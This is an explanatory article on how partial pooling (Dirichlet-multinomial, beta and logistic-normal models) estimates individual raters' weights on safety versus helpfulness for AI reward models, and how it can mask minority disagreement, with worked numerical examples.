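# Partial pooling of raters' weights on safety and helpfulness, and the disagreement it can hide

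## How raters' weights on safety and helpfulness are estimated

AI developers train language models partly on the judgements of raters, who compare a model's answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Raters commonly compare answers on safety, meaning that an answer does not risk harm, and helpfulness, meaning that it does what the user asked. When the two conflict, raters differ in how much of one they will give up for the other. Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating these differences when each rater has made only a few judgements. It estimates the weight a rater gives each aim from both that rater's judgements and the distribution of weights across the group. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can also make raters look more alike than they are.

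Suppose a user wants to come off a prescribed sleeping pill without seeing a doctor. Answer A lays out a week-by-week schedule for cutting the dose. Answer B warns that stopping can be dangerous and sends the user to a pharmacist, but gives no schedule. These answers form a conflict pair, which is two answers to the same request where one is safer and the other is more helpful. One rater, Ana, picks A, and another, Ben, picks B. They may agree entirely that A is more helpful and B is safer, but still choose differently because Ben gives safety more weight than Ana does.

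### From choices to a reward model

A reward model learns from such choices to score answers, and its scores then steer the training of the AI system. The usual data, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), are records of a request, two answers and the answer that a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects these records to scores. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability of a preference at

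P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer has a 50% probability of being chosen over another with the same reward, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. Halpern and colleagues point out that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large share of the model's answers, so a modest error in the rewards can have a large effect on the finished system.

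The formula has no term for the rater. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that justifies leaving it out. Each answer has a single true value, each rater perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two answers is an independent random draw from a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the true values are the same for Ana and Ben, and any difference between their choices is due to chance. But if Ben consistently chooses the safer answer, the differences in his biases are not independent draws, and the model has no parameter to capture the pattern. *PEBS* (2026), a study of how raters differ in their use of rating scales, says that a model that ignores the rater's identity is fitted to an average rater who corresponds to no actual person.

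Sometimes individual raters' scores are lost before any modelling starts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which calls for developers to release individual judgements, notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first contained only the mean scores of five annotators. Nobody could have worked out from those means which annotators had weighed safety heavily. A later update added the individual judgements.

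### Objective weights and two ways to infer them

Objective weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that measure how much each objective counts in a rater's judgement. Ana might have a weight of 0.25 on safety and 0.75 on helpfulness, and Ben the reverse. Analysts can't observe these weights, so they infer them, either by counting how often each objective decides a rater's choices or by modelling how the choices respond to the answers' scores.

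The counting approach uses the multinomial distribution, the distribution of counts over several categories in a fixed number of independent trials. Beed, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) applied it to parking in *Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Improving Weights for Solving Multi-Objective Route Optimization Problem*. They asked 50 drivers which of three objectives mattered most in choosing a route to a car park. Sixteen named distance, 14 named travel speed and 20 named the availability of spaces, which gives raw weights of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. They then combined the counts with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. With two objectives, it is the beta distribution. The resulting weights were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.41.

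Those weights belong to the drivers as a group. With one vote per person, identical drivers, each weighing all three objectives, would produce the same pattern of votes as drivers who each care about only one. Repeated choices by the same person remove this ambiguity. *Hierarchical Models*, a chapter of statistics course notes, uses an example in which 28 people each guessed ten times which of their hands an experimenter was hovering over, giving a separate count for each person. Estimating the spread of raters' weights likewise requires at least some raters who have judged more than one pair.

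It also requires knowing which objective decided each choice. One option is to ask the rater, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* warns that this is costly and that people's accounts of their reasoning often don't match how they decided. Another is to have a language model guess. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o infers the likely reasons behind each preference along five dimensions, including harmlessness and informativeness. But it picks one sub-feature within each dimension and never chooses between dimensions, so the labels don't provide a weight for harmlessness relative to informativeness.

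Conflict pairs allow a simpler rule, which counts each choice of the safer answer toward safety and each choice of the more helpful answer toward helpfulness. However, the counts depend on which pairs a rater saw. Ana accepted the risk in a tapering schedule but might well reject it in a recipe for a toxic gas. Two raters' counts are therefore comparable only if they saw the same pairs, or pairs of similar difficulty.

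A logistic model deals with this by taking into account how far apart the answers are. Write ΔS for answer A's safety score minus answer B's, ΔH for the same difference in helpfulness, and w for the rater's weight on safety. Then

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(w·ΔS + (1 − w)·ΔH))

where β measures how consistently the rater follows the weighted difference. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, the schedule scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and the warning 0.9 and 0.5. The differences are −0.6 and +0.4. With β at 5, Ana chooses the schedule with a probability of 68% and Ben with a probability of 15%. A rater with a safety weight of exactly 0.4 would be indifferent. A single Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on many judgements of this pair from equal numbers of Anas and Bens, would settle on 41%, which describes neither of them.

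This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward built from two features. Sun and colleagues note that when the reward is a linear combination of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The regression returns one coefficient per objective, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights, provided the coefficients are positive. In *REMOR* (2025), a project that trains a model to write peer reviews, the standard fit gave some aspects of a review negative weights. The researchers judged that this made no sense and constrained the weights to be positive before building a reward. The two scores also need a common scale, since stretching the safety scale shrinks the safety coefficient.

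The linear form is an assumption, and *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when evaluators' preferences are not linear, models that treat them as linear can be badly wrong about which criteria matter more. For example, a rater who ignores small risks but refuses large ones has no single weight on safety. Safety scores can also be correlated with other properties of an answer, so *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinicians' choices between answers, runs separate regressions on rated accuracy and harmlessness, on refusal and escalation, and on surface properties such as length and clarity. These show how well each group of features predicts choices, but not how clinicians trade safety off against the other features.

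The logistic model extends easily to many raters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave each annotator in the Community Alignment dataset their own coefficient for a feature (a varying slope) and assumed that these slopes follow a normal distribution around a shared mean. Annotators disagreed most sharply about layout. On average they clearly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs, a minority that the average alone would have hidden.

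### Complete, no and partial pooling

Whichever approach supplies the data, the analyst has to decide how much one rater's judgements should inform the estimates for another. Complete pooling fits one set of parameters to all raters. No pooling fits each rater's parameters using only that rater's judgements. Partial pooling also gives each rater their own parameters, but lets the other raters' judgements influence the estimates.

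The Stan project, which develops Bayesian statistics software, published a comparison using the 1970 batting records of 18 baseball players. It used each player's first 45 attempts of the season and checked the results against the rest of the season. The mathematics would be the same if each player were a rater, each attempt a conflict pair and each hit a choice of the safer answer.

| Player | Hits in 45 | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | Rest of season |
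|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 18 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Billy Williams | 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Max Alvis | 7 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The estimates are posterior means, the average values of the unknown success rate after taking the data into account. Partial pooling came closest for Clemente and Alvis, whose starts were partly luck. For Williams, a good hitter with a poor start, even complete pooling came closer than partial pooling. Shrinkage, the pull of an individual estimate towards the group mean, improves estimates on the whole but can still be wrong about a particular person.

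How strongly to pull each estimate toward the group average is uncertain. With 18 players, the 80% interval for the parameter that sets this strength ran from about 25 to more than 200. A player's own record counts about twice as much as the group at the low end and about a fifth as much at the high end. The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the group's distribution. In the Stan analysis, the players' estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.32 with a beta distribution, but only from 0.24 to 0.29 with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. The second model makes the players look more alike, although both used the same 45 attempts per player.

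Reward modelling has mostly used complete pooling. Without any pooling, each rater would need a separate model, and a single rater seldom supplies enough comparisons to train one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal to use as many models as there are raters. The proposal worked on synthetic data, but nobody had shown that it worked on larger problems.

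### The Dirichlet-multinomial model line by line

For counts, the standard partially pooled model has four lines. The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and j stands for any one rater.

- m ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)
- γ ~ a distribution over positive numbers
- wⱼ ~ Dirichlet(γm)
- nⱼ ~ Multinomial(Nⱼ, wⱼ)

The model assumes that each rater's weights come from a distribution centred on the group mean weights, m. The prior on m is a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one, which treats every division of the weights as equally plausible before seeing the data. The model also assumes that all raters share this single centre.

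The concentration, γ, sets how tightly raters' weights cluster round that centre. If the group mean weight on safety is 0.5, a γ of 4 gives raters' weights a standard deviation of 0.22, and a γ of 99 reduces it to 0.05. As γ becomes very large, the model approaches complete pooling. The model estimates γ along with everything else, so the amount of pooling depends partly on the data, but the same γ applies to all raters and objectives. The prior on γ can matter a good deal when there are few raters.

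The line for wⱼ gives each rater a personal set of weights, drawn independently from the common distribution. This assumes that the raters are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one from another before the analyst sees the data. *Hierarchical Model*, another set of statistics notes, formally defines observations as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Exchangeable raters can still disagree, but the analyst has no prior reason to expect Ben, in particular, to be the cautious one. If half the raters are nurses and the analyst expects nurses to be stricter about medicines, the assumption fails for the group as a whole, and one remedy is a separate m for nurses.

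Treating raters as exchangeable allows each rater's data to inform the estimates for the others. *Aspirin*, a worked example that combines six studies of the drug's effect on survival after a heart attack, explains that the studies "borrow strength" from a common distribution, which adds some bias but improves precision. The shape of that distribution also matters. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can have a single hump or pile up at the extremes, but it cannot represent one group of raters with weights around 0.25 and another with weights around 0.75.

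nⱼ is the list of counts for rater j, who has made Nⱼ choices. The multinomial line assumes that exactly one objective decides each choice, that the choices are independent, and that the rater's weights stay the same from one request to the next. The last assumption fails for a rater who is strict about medicines and relaxed about insults. It also fails for a rater who clicks carelessly towards the end of a shift, and the careless clicks will still count as evidence about that rater's weights.

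Given m and γ, the posterior mean of a rater's weight on an objective has a simple form:

(count for that objective + γ × group mean weight) / (number of choices + γ)

The concentration, γ, thus acts like a number of extra choices added to each rater's record from the group. The model learns γ from how much the raters' counts vary beyond chance. If all raters make N choices, differences in their weights multiply the variance of the counts by (N + γ)/(1 + γ). For 20 choices and a γ of 4, the factor is 4.8, which is large enough to detect with a reasonably large group of raters. For a single choice, the factor is 1 for any γ, which is why the drivers' votes could not be used to estimate how much the drivers differed.

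The same distribution of weights can be used with the logistic model. One probability for each pair then replaces the multinomial line. The posterior mean has no simple formula, so software has to approximate it.

### Where the disagreement can drop out

Heterogeneity, meaning real differences between raters as distinct from random error in their judgements, can be lost at three points. First, a model with a single shared set of weights cannot estimate how much the weights vary between raters. Second, researchers may estimate γ but publish only m, so readers see a consensus even though the fitted model contains the disagreement. Third, the developer may train the reward model on comparisons with the raters' identities removed, in which case even a careful account of how raters differ has no effect on the AI system. Movva and colleagues went some way towards addressing all three. They estimated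 and published the spread, and found that giving annotators their own coefficient for paragraphs versus lists improved the prediction of held-out choices by about 1% with 16 conversations per annotator.

Few studies estimate raters' weights on safety and helpfulness directly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) perhaps comes closest. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated what mattered to them in an AI system and then rated AI answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average and helpfulness at 89.6. They differed more about safety, with a standard deviation of 25.1 against 14.3 for helpfulness. These figures are a poor basis for estimating weights because, across seven attributes, people who called an attribute important did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher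 on the text measure designed for it.

The ratings gave more information about the group than about any one person. Participants differed stably in how much they penalised the language of refusals and disclaimers, which is at best a rough proxy for safety. But with a median of six conversations each, their individual weights were almost impossible to recover. Estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, averaged over all the features studied. With so little information about each person, partial pooling has to pull individual estimates nearly all the way to the mean, and the resulting similarity would not be evidence that the participants agree.

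Much of the evidence on what pooling hides therefore comes from related problems. Some of it comes from ratings of safety alone, which involve no trade-off with helpfulness, and some from weights on very different objectives, such as the features of a phone.

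## Two camps of raters in one model, worked through

In a constructed example, we know each rater's true weights and can check the model's estimates against them, which is never possible with real data. The simplest examples treat the share of conflict pairs in which a rater picks the safer answer as that rater's safety weight, so a rater with a weight of 0.8 picks the safer answer in 80% of them. In reality this holds only for certain sets of pairs, but it keeps the arithmetic short and isolates the effect of pooling.

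### The shrinkage formula

With two objectives, the prior on a rater's safety weight, w, is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

w^(γm − 1) × (1 − w)^(γ(1 − m) − 1)

where m is now the group mean weight on safety alone. Suppose a rater favours safety k times in n conflict pairs. The probability of that record is proportional to w^k × (1 − w)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents:

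w^(γm + k − 1) × (1 − w)^(γ(1 − m) + n − k − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with parameters γm + k and γ(1 − m) + n − k. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, which yields the two-objective form of the posterior mean formula:

(γm + k) / (γ + n)

The same quantity is a weighted average of the rater's own share, k/n, and the group mean, m, with a weight of γ/(γ + n) on the group mean. It is halfway between the two for a rater with γ judgements, and a tenth of the way from k/n to m for a rater with 9γ.

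Course notes from the University of South Carolina show how sample size affects a model's estimates of two schools' average scores. One school averaged 65.0 over four observations, and the model lowered this to 57.1. The other averaged 64.4 over 19 observations, and the model lowered this only to 61.8. The second school therefore had the higher estimate, although its raw average was lower.

### An even split

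In a group of 100 raters, 50 have a safety weight of 0.8 and 50 have a weight of 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and every rater is 0.3 away from it, so the variance is 0.09. A beta distribution with mean m and concentration γ has a variance of m(1 − m)/(γ + 1), and setting 0.25/(γ + 1) equal to 0.09 gives a γ of about 1.8. A rater who picks the safer answer in 8 of 10 pairs then has an estimated weight of (0.9 + 8)/(1.8 + 10), or about 0.75.

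Matching the variance is a shortcut for a full Bayesian fit, which weights each possible γ by the prior and by how probable it makes the observed counts. With ten choices per rater and many raters, the best-fitting γ in this example is about 2.1, which also gives 0.75.

The result is much worse if the analyst fixes γ at 20, perhaps expecting raters to agree. That value implies a standard deviation of 0.11 between raters, but the true figure is 0.30. The rater with 8 safe choices out of 10 then gets an estimated weight of (10 + 8)/(20 + 10) = 0.60. The 95% interval, roughly 0.42 to 0.76, excludes the true weight of 0.8. It is also narrower than the interval under the better γ, which makes the worse estimate look more precise.

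Beed and colleagues made a similar comparison in their driver survey. For a sample of ten votes, split 2, 3 and 5, they report that the error variance of the first weight falls from 0.016 to 0.00005 under the Bayesian model. By their variance formula, a drop that large requires a prior equivalent to well over 150 extra votes. A single set of ten votes can't show that such a strong prior is justified, so the lower variance is not evidence that the estimated weight is more accurate.

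In the even split, the model correctly estimates the group mean as 0.5, though no rater has that weight. With ten choices per rater, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.44 to 0.56, and with 1,000 raters it would narrow to between 0.48 and 0.52. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so adding raters narrows it however deeply they disagree. The fitted beta distribution is hardly a better guide to individuals. With γ at 1.8 it is nearly flat, and it places about 19% of raters between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are none.

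With ten choices per rater, the individual estimates still show the split. When all raters make the same number of choices, the formula moves every share towards the mean by the same proportion, so a histogram of the estimates has the same shape as a histogram of the raw shares, only narrower. With ten choices each, it has two humps, near 0.25 and 0.75 when γ is 1.8, or at 0.40 and 0.60 when γ is 20. But with three choices each, the expected proportions of raters with zero, one, two and three safe choices are 26%, 24%, 24% and 26%, so even the raw counts don't show two humps. An analyst can therefore learn very little from a flat histogram of such short records about whether there are two camps.

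### A small minority

Suppose that 90 raters have a safety weight of 0.3 and 10 have a weight of 0.9. The group mean is 0.36 and the variance is 0.0324, which gives a γ of about 6.1. After ten judgements, a minority rater has made nine safe choices on average, so the estimated weight is (2.2 + 9)/(6.1 + 10), or about 0.70. After five judgements, the average estimate is 0.60. Pooling moves a majority rater's estimate only from 0.30 to 0.32 after ten judgements.

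The minority's weights move further because they start further from the mean. The formula closes the same fraction of the gap for everyone with the same number of judgements, but the mean lies close to the majority, so the minority's gap is nine times as wide. A small minority also leads to a larger γ, because a few unusual raters add little to the variance of the whole group and the model therefore treats raters as mostly alike. The pull towards the mean is stronger for raters with few judgements, because γ then outweighs their own choices.

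The table shows how these effects combine. In each row, the minority has a weight of 0.9 and everyone else has a weight of 0.3. The last three columns give the average estimate for a minority rater.

| Minority's share of raters | Group mean | γ | After 5 judgements | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
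| 10% | 0.36 | 6.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 59 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

A single dissenter among a hundred raters barely shows up in the model's estimates after ten judgements. Even after 50, the estimate of the dissenter's weight is closer to the majority's than a reader would expect from the raw record.

Partial pooling still improves the estimates on average, as it should. In the 90–10 group, with ten judgements per rater, using each rater's raw share as the estimate gives a mean squared error of 0.020, and partial pooling reduces it to 0.012. The error falls by more than half for the majority, from 0.021 to 0.009, but rises fivefold for the minority, from 0.009 to 0.045. A developer who checks only the average would miss that increase.

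The minority's records are also fairly clear. A record of nine safe choices in ten is about 2,800 times as likely from a rater with a weight of 0.9 as from one with a weight of 0.3. Even though the second kind of rater is nine times as common, such a record leaves little doubt about the rater's camp. The single beta distribution can't use this information because it doesn't separate raters into camps, but a mixture model could. The fitted distribution has one peak, near 0.3, and places only about 1% of raters above 0.8, when the true figure is 10%. It therefore attributes most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.9 to chance.

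Raters can also change order when their records differ in length, as the schools did. With the same γ and group mean, a rater who makes five safe choices out of five has an estimated weight of 0.65, below the 0.77 of a rater who makes 18 out of 20. That is reasonable, since five choices are weak evidence. But if cautious raters work more slowly and finish fewer pairs, the model will pull their weights more strongly towards the mean and understate the difference between the camps.

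### Why the estimates spread less than the raters

Posterior means vary less than the true weights even when every assumption of the model is correct. This follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the weights into two parts:

Var(w) = Var(E[w | data]) + E[Var(w | data)]

The left side is the true variance between raters. The first term on the right is the variance of their posterior means, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains about each rater. Finite data leave some uncertainty, so the second term is above zero and the first is smaller than the true variance. In the beta model, with n judgements per rater, the posterior means have n/(n + γ) of the true variance.

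In the 90–10 group, the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.18, while the posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.14 after ten judgements and 0.12 after five. In the even split, the posterior means are only slightly less spread out than the true weights, with a standard deviation of 0.28 after ten judgements compared with 0.30. A histogram of posterior means therefore makes raters look more alike than they are, especially when they have made few judgements or when γ is high.

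An analyst can avoid this by drawing a random value from each rater's posterior distribution, plotting the draws and repeating this many times. The draws include the remaining uncertainty, so they restore the second term. With γ at 1.8, draws for the even split have a standard deviation of about 0.30, which is correct. With γ fixed at 20, the standard deviation is only 0.14, because each posterior distribution is based on the same mistaken assumption. A well-chosen γ also doesn't correct an assumed distribution that has the wrong shape. In the 90–10 group, the posterior distribution for a rater with nine safe choices out of ten has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so few draws reach 0.9.

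*Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes another remedy, constrained Bayes, which Thomas Louis proposed in 1984. It chooses the estimates with the smallest squared error among those whose mean and variance match the posterior estimates for the whole group. This stretches the posterior means away from their average. In the 90–10 group with ten judgements per rater, the stretch factor is 1.27, which moves a minority rater's estimate from 0.70 to 0.79 and a majority rater's from 0.32 to 0.31.

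Constrained Bayes gives up some accuracy about individuals to better estimate how the group is distributed. A developer should use Ben's posterior mean to decide how to treat him, but should not use the spread of posterior means to report how much raters differ. The stretched estimates still match only the mean and variance, and according to the same work, they can describe a strongly skewed distribution badly. A group with a 10% minority far to one side has such a distribution.

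### How much a wrong shape matters

The beta distribution describes both example groups poorly. Statisticians have argued for decades about how much harm such a mistake does, mostly in models that assume that differences between people are normally distributed. In 1996, Geert Verbeke and Emmanuel Lesaffre showed that when people fall into separate groups, a histogram of estimates from a normal model may not show the groups, especially if the measurements are noisy.

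Ghidey, Lesaffre and Verbeke repeated the simulation in *A note on the evaluation of triple-goal estimates in linear mixed models*. They placed half of 54 simulated people around −2 and half around 2, and gave each person up to seven measurements. With a measurement-error variance of 0.33, the estimates showed two humps. With a variance of 15, they looked like a single normal group. The researchers also tried triple-goal estimates, a later method from Shen and Louis that aims to estimate individual values, rankings and the overall distribution well together. When the true distribution was normal, triple-goal estimates described it better than posterior means did, with only about 5% more error for individuals. When there were two groups and a lot of noise, triple-goal estimates also failed to show the groups, because they start from the same posterior distributions.

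A prior with two groups helped less when the measurements were noisier. At an error variance of 9, it reduced the error in the estimated distribution by about 17%. At 16, the reduction was only 6%, and the individual estimates were slightly worse than under the normal prior. No choice of prior can recover groups that the measurements barely distinguish. But the two-group prior did no visible harm when the researchers applied it to people who formed a single group, which is an argument for trying it.

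McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011) replied to a broader set of such warnings in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, arguing that assuming the wrong shape often does little harm to the estimates researchers want. In their simulation, 200 people each gave between 2 and 40 yes-or-no responses, and the true differences between people followed a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. Assuming a normal distribution increased the squared error of the individual estimates by about 5% with two responses per person and about 20% with larger numbers. A more flexible model did worse than the normal model until there were about ten responses per person, because it had to estimate the shape from the data.

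McCulloch and Neuhaus found similar stability in records of high blood pressure from 1,378 women over four visits. Under four very different assumed distributions, the estimated effect of each further visit stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 on the log-odds scale. But the histograms of individual estimates changed with the assumption. Assuming a three-point distribution produced clumps, and assuming an exponential one produced a long tail. They concede that such histograms can reflect the assumed shape instead of the true one, and call them unreliable for checking the assumption.

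Their reassurance applies to estimating a drug's effect or the average error across people, but less to looking for camps of raters. Whether the raters form one group or two depends on the shape of the distribution, which is where they found the most sensitivity. They also acknowledge earlier simulations in which assuming a normal distribution moderately reduced accuracy because the true distribution had only two points, as it does in both example groups. In logistic models, assuming the wrong shape can also bias the intercept, which sets the overall level of responses, so even the estimated group mean is not always reliable.

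In the more recent *Random effects misspecification and its consequences for prediction* (2025), Vu, Hui and colleagues simulated a small minority. People gave yes-or-no responses, and 10% of them belonged to a group far to one side of the other 90%. With 200 people and 40 responses each, assuming a normal distribution gave nearly double the squared error of a two-group model. With 100 people and 20 responses each, the normal model did better, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of estimating a mixture from yes-or-no data. When the groups were equal in size, the normal assumption increased the error by 13% to 20%.

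These results follow the same mathematics as the beta examples. A normal prior pulls everyone towards one overall mean, and the squared error grows with the square of a person's distance from it. A two-group prior pulls each person mostly towards the nearer group. Vu and colleagues compared the two models on a survey of hourly wages from 888 people and estimated similar average errors, 0.0112 for the normal model and 0.0108 for the two-group model. The gap was wider among the highest earners, whom the normal model pulled too far towards the middle. The average error can therefore support McCulloch and Neuhaus even when the estimates for a small group at one end are much worse.

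Wrongly assuming a normal distribution can also affect inferences about how much raters disagree. In *Random Effects Misspecification Can Have Severe Consequences for Random Effects Inference*, Hui, Muller and Welsh studied models for continuous outcomes. They found that the estimated variance between groups still approaches the true value as the data grow without limit, but that confidence intervals for the variance can miss the true value far too often, even with more groups or larger ones. An interval for γ may therefore be less reliable than the estimate itself, although their proof doesn't cover the beta model.

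They are more hopeful than McCulloch and Neuhaus about detecting the problem, and report that simple plots of the individual estimates have reasonable power to detect it. The length of the records probably explains part of the difference. Plots can show camps when each rater has made enough choices to move their estimate away from the prior. In the even split, ten choices per rater were enough, but three were not.

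### Two limits of the Dirichlet distribution

With two objectives, the failure to represent camps is a matter of simple algebra. The beta density is level where

(γm − 1)/w = (γ(1 − m) − 1)/(1 − w)

This equation has at most one solution between 0 and 1, except in the flat case. Two humps with a dip between them would need three solutions, so no values of m and γ can produce one camp at 0.3 and another at 0.7.

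Adding objectives brings a second limit, because one γ controls the spread of all the weights. Suppose every rater gives style a weight of 0.2. Half give safety 0.6 and helpfulness 0.2, and the other half give safety 0.2 and helpfulness 0.6. The weight on safety has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, which requires a γ of 5. The weight on style doesn't vary, which requires an infinite γ. If the analyst sets γ at 5 to fit safety, the model implies a standard deviation of 0.16 for style, when the true value is zero. If the analyst compromises on 20, the implied standard deviation for style is still 0.09, and the one for safety falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

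This also affects individual estimates. When γ is 5, a rater who chooses on style in four of ten cases has an estimated style weight of 0.33. That estimate is too high, because the other raters' records are all consistent with a weight of 0.2 and the four was a fluke. For safety, the same γ is about right. A single γ can therefore shrink estimates too little on one objective and too much on another.

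The Dirichlet distribution also restricts the relations between objectives. *A flexible Bayesian tool for CoDa mixed models* (2023) gives the covariance between any two proportions, which in terms of m and γ is −m₁m₂/(γ + 1) and therefore always negative. Some negative covariance is inevitable, since weights that sum to one can't all rise together. But the Dirichlet rules out positive covariance between any pair, even though raters who care more about safety might also care more about honesty, at the expense of helpfulness. *Schlömilch integrals and probability distributions on the simplex* (2022) names positive covariance and multiple peaks as features that a more general family can represent and the Dirichlet can't.

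The usual alternative is the logistic-normal distribution. It draws a score for each objective from a joint normal distribution, which allows any pattern of correlations between the scores. The model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (2026) notes that the covariance matrix of the scores allows a richer range of dependence than the Dirichlet does, and *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2* (2024) recommends the logistic-normal for the same reason. Both works use it to divide up the variance that a regression explains, but the mathematics also applies to raters' weights.

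In the style example, an analyst could fix the score for style at zero and let the scores for safety and helpfulness vary in opposite directions. Fitting this model to the two camps gives both scores a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.55. For about 95% of raters, the weight on safety is then between 0.09 and 0.77, and the weight on style is between 0.15 and 0.22. This is much closer to the raters' true weights than any Dirichlet distribution can get.

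With the more flexible logistic-normal, the posterior mean no longer has a simple formula, and the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of objectives. For ten objectives, an unrestricted logistic-normal has 54 parameters, compared with ten for a Dirichlet distribution, and a few judgements per rater may not be enough to determine them all. The logistic-normal is also not much better at representing separate camps, so these still require a mixture. With two objectives it can have peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, but the density halfway between them is only 3% lower than at the peaks.

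### When choice shares are not weights

All these calculations treated a rater's share of safe choices as an estimate of the rater's weight. But suppose a rater has a safety weight of 0.6 and applies it without random error. In each conflict pair, one answer leads by s points on safety and the other by h points on helpfulness, and the rater picks the safer answer whenever 0.6s is greater than 0.4h. If the two gaps are equal in every pair, the rater picks the safer answer 100% of the time, and a model that counts choices would put the safety weight near one.

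Every pair has a break-even weight, h/(s + h), at which a rater would be indifferent between the two answers. An error-free rater picks the safer answer whenever the rater's own weight is above the break-even weight, and only then. The share of pairs in which a rater picks the safer answer therefore equals the rater's weight for every rater only if the break-even weights are evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

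| Safety weight | Share of safe choices, equal gaps | Helpfulness gap twice the safety gap | Break-even weights spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

On pairs with equal gaps, raters with weights of 0.45 and 0.6 look like opposites, while those with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 look identical. When the helpfulness gap is twice as large, three quite different raters all appear to ignore safety. Partial pooling can't correct either picture. If half the raters always choose the safer answer and half never do, the estimated γ is very small and the raters' weights are hardly shrunk. If all the raters choose alike, the estimated γ is large and the fitted weights show a consensus. A dataset can therefore exaggerate or hide disagreement before the analyst makes any decision about pooling.

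The logistic model takes the gaps into account, but it may not be able to separate a rater's weight from β, the rater's consistency. Suppose both gaps are always 0.5. A rater with a safety weight of 0.8 and a β of 5 picks the safer answer 82% of the time, and so does a rater with a weight of 0.6 and a β of 15. Distinguishing the first rater's stronger preference from the second's greater consistency requires pairs with different ratios of the gaps, however many pairs there are. If the safety gap is 0.3 and the helpfulness gap is 0.6, the first rater picks the safer answer 65% of the time and the second only 29%.

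Some methods assume that all raters are equally consistent. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes building a jury of personalised reward models, each a weighted combination of shared reward functions. The method estimates non-negative weights that sum to one for each annotator but sets β to 1 for everyone. The learned reward functions can absorb the annotators' average consistency, but not the differences between annotators. Suppose an analyst sets β to 5 for everyone and shows raters only pairs with equal gaps of 0.5. A very consistent rater with a true weight of 0.6 and a β of 15 then appears to have a weight of 0.8, while a careless rater with a true weight of 0.8 and a β of 1.7 appears to have a weight of 0.6. The estimates reverse the two raters' positions, and a histogram of the estimates wouldn't reveal this.

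The opposite approach lets consistency vary between raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and each rater's reliability together, assuming that more competent raters follow the reward more closely when they choose. This should help with raters who click at random. But if such a model assumes one reward for everybody, a careful rater with minority weights will keep departing from it, and the model may treat the disagreement as incompetence. In the 90–10 group, the ten most cautious raters would be the most likely to look unreliable.

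Showing raters the same pairs twice gives some independent evidence of how far the pairs explain their choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or the order of the options changes. Suppose two raters both pick the safer answer 80% of the time across varied pairs. If the first makes no errors and the pair fully determines each choice, that rater would give the same answers the second time. If the second picks the safer answer with a probability of 80% in every pair, that rater would repeat an answer only 68% of the time.

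The same work suggests giving less weight to unreliable annotators when training a reward model. That could remove real preferences along with the noise. Raters who are nearly indifferent between two answers will often change their minds, even if they judge as carefully as everyone else. With β at 5 and equal gaps of 0.5, a rater with a safety weight of 0.5 makes the same choice again half the time, and one with a weight of 0.8 does so 70% of the time. A developer who discounts raters for inconsistency on such pairs will therefore reduce the moderates' influence first.

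## Fifty students weighing phone features with the Bayesian best-worst method

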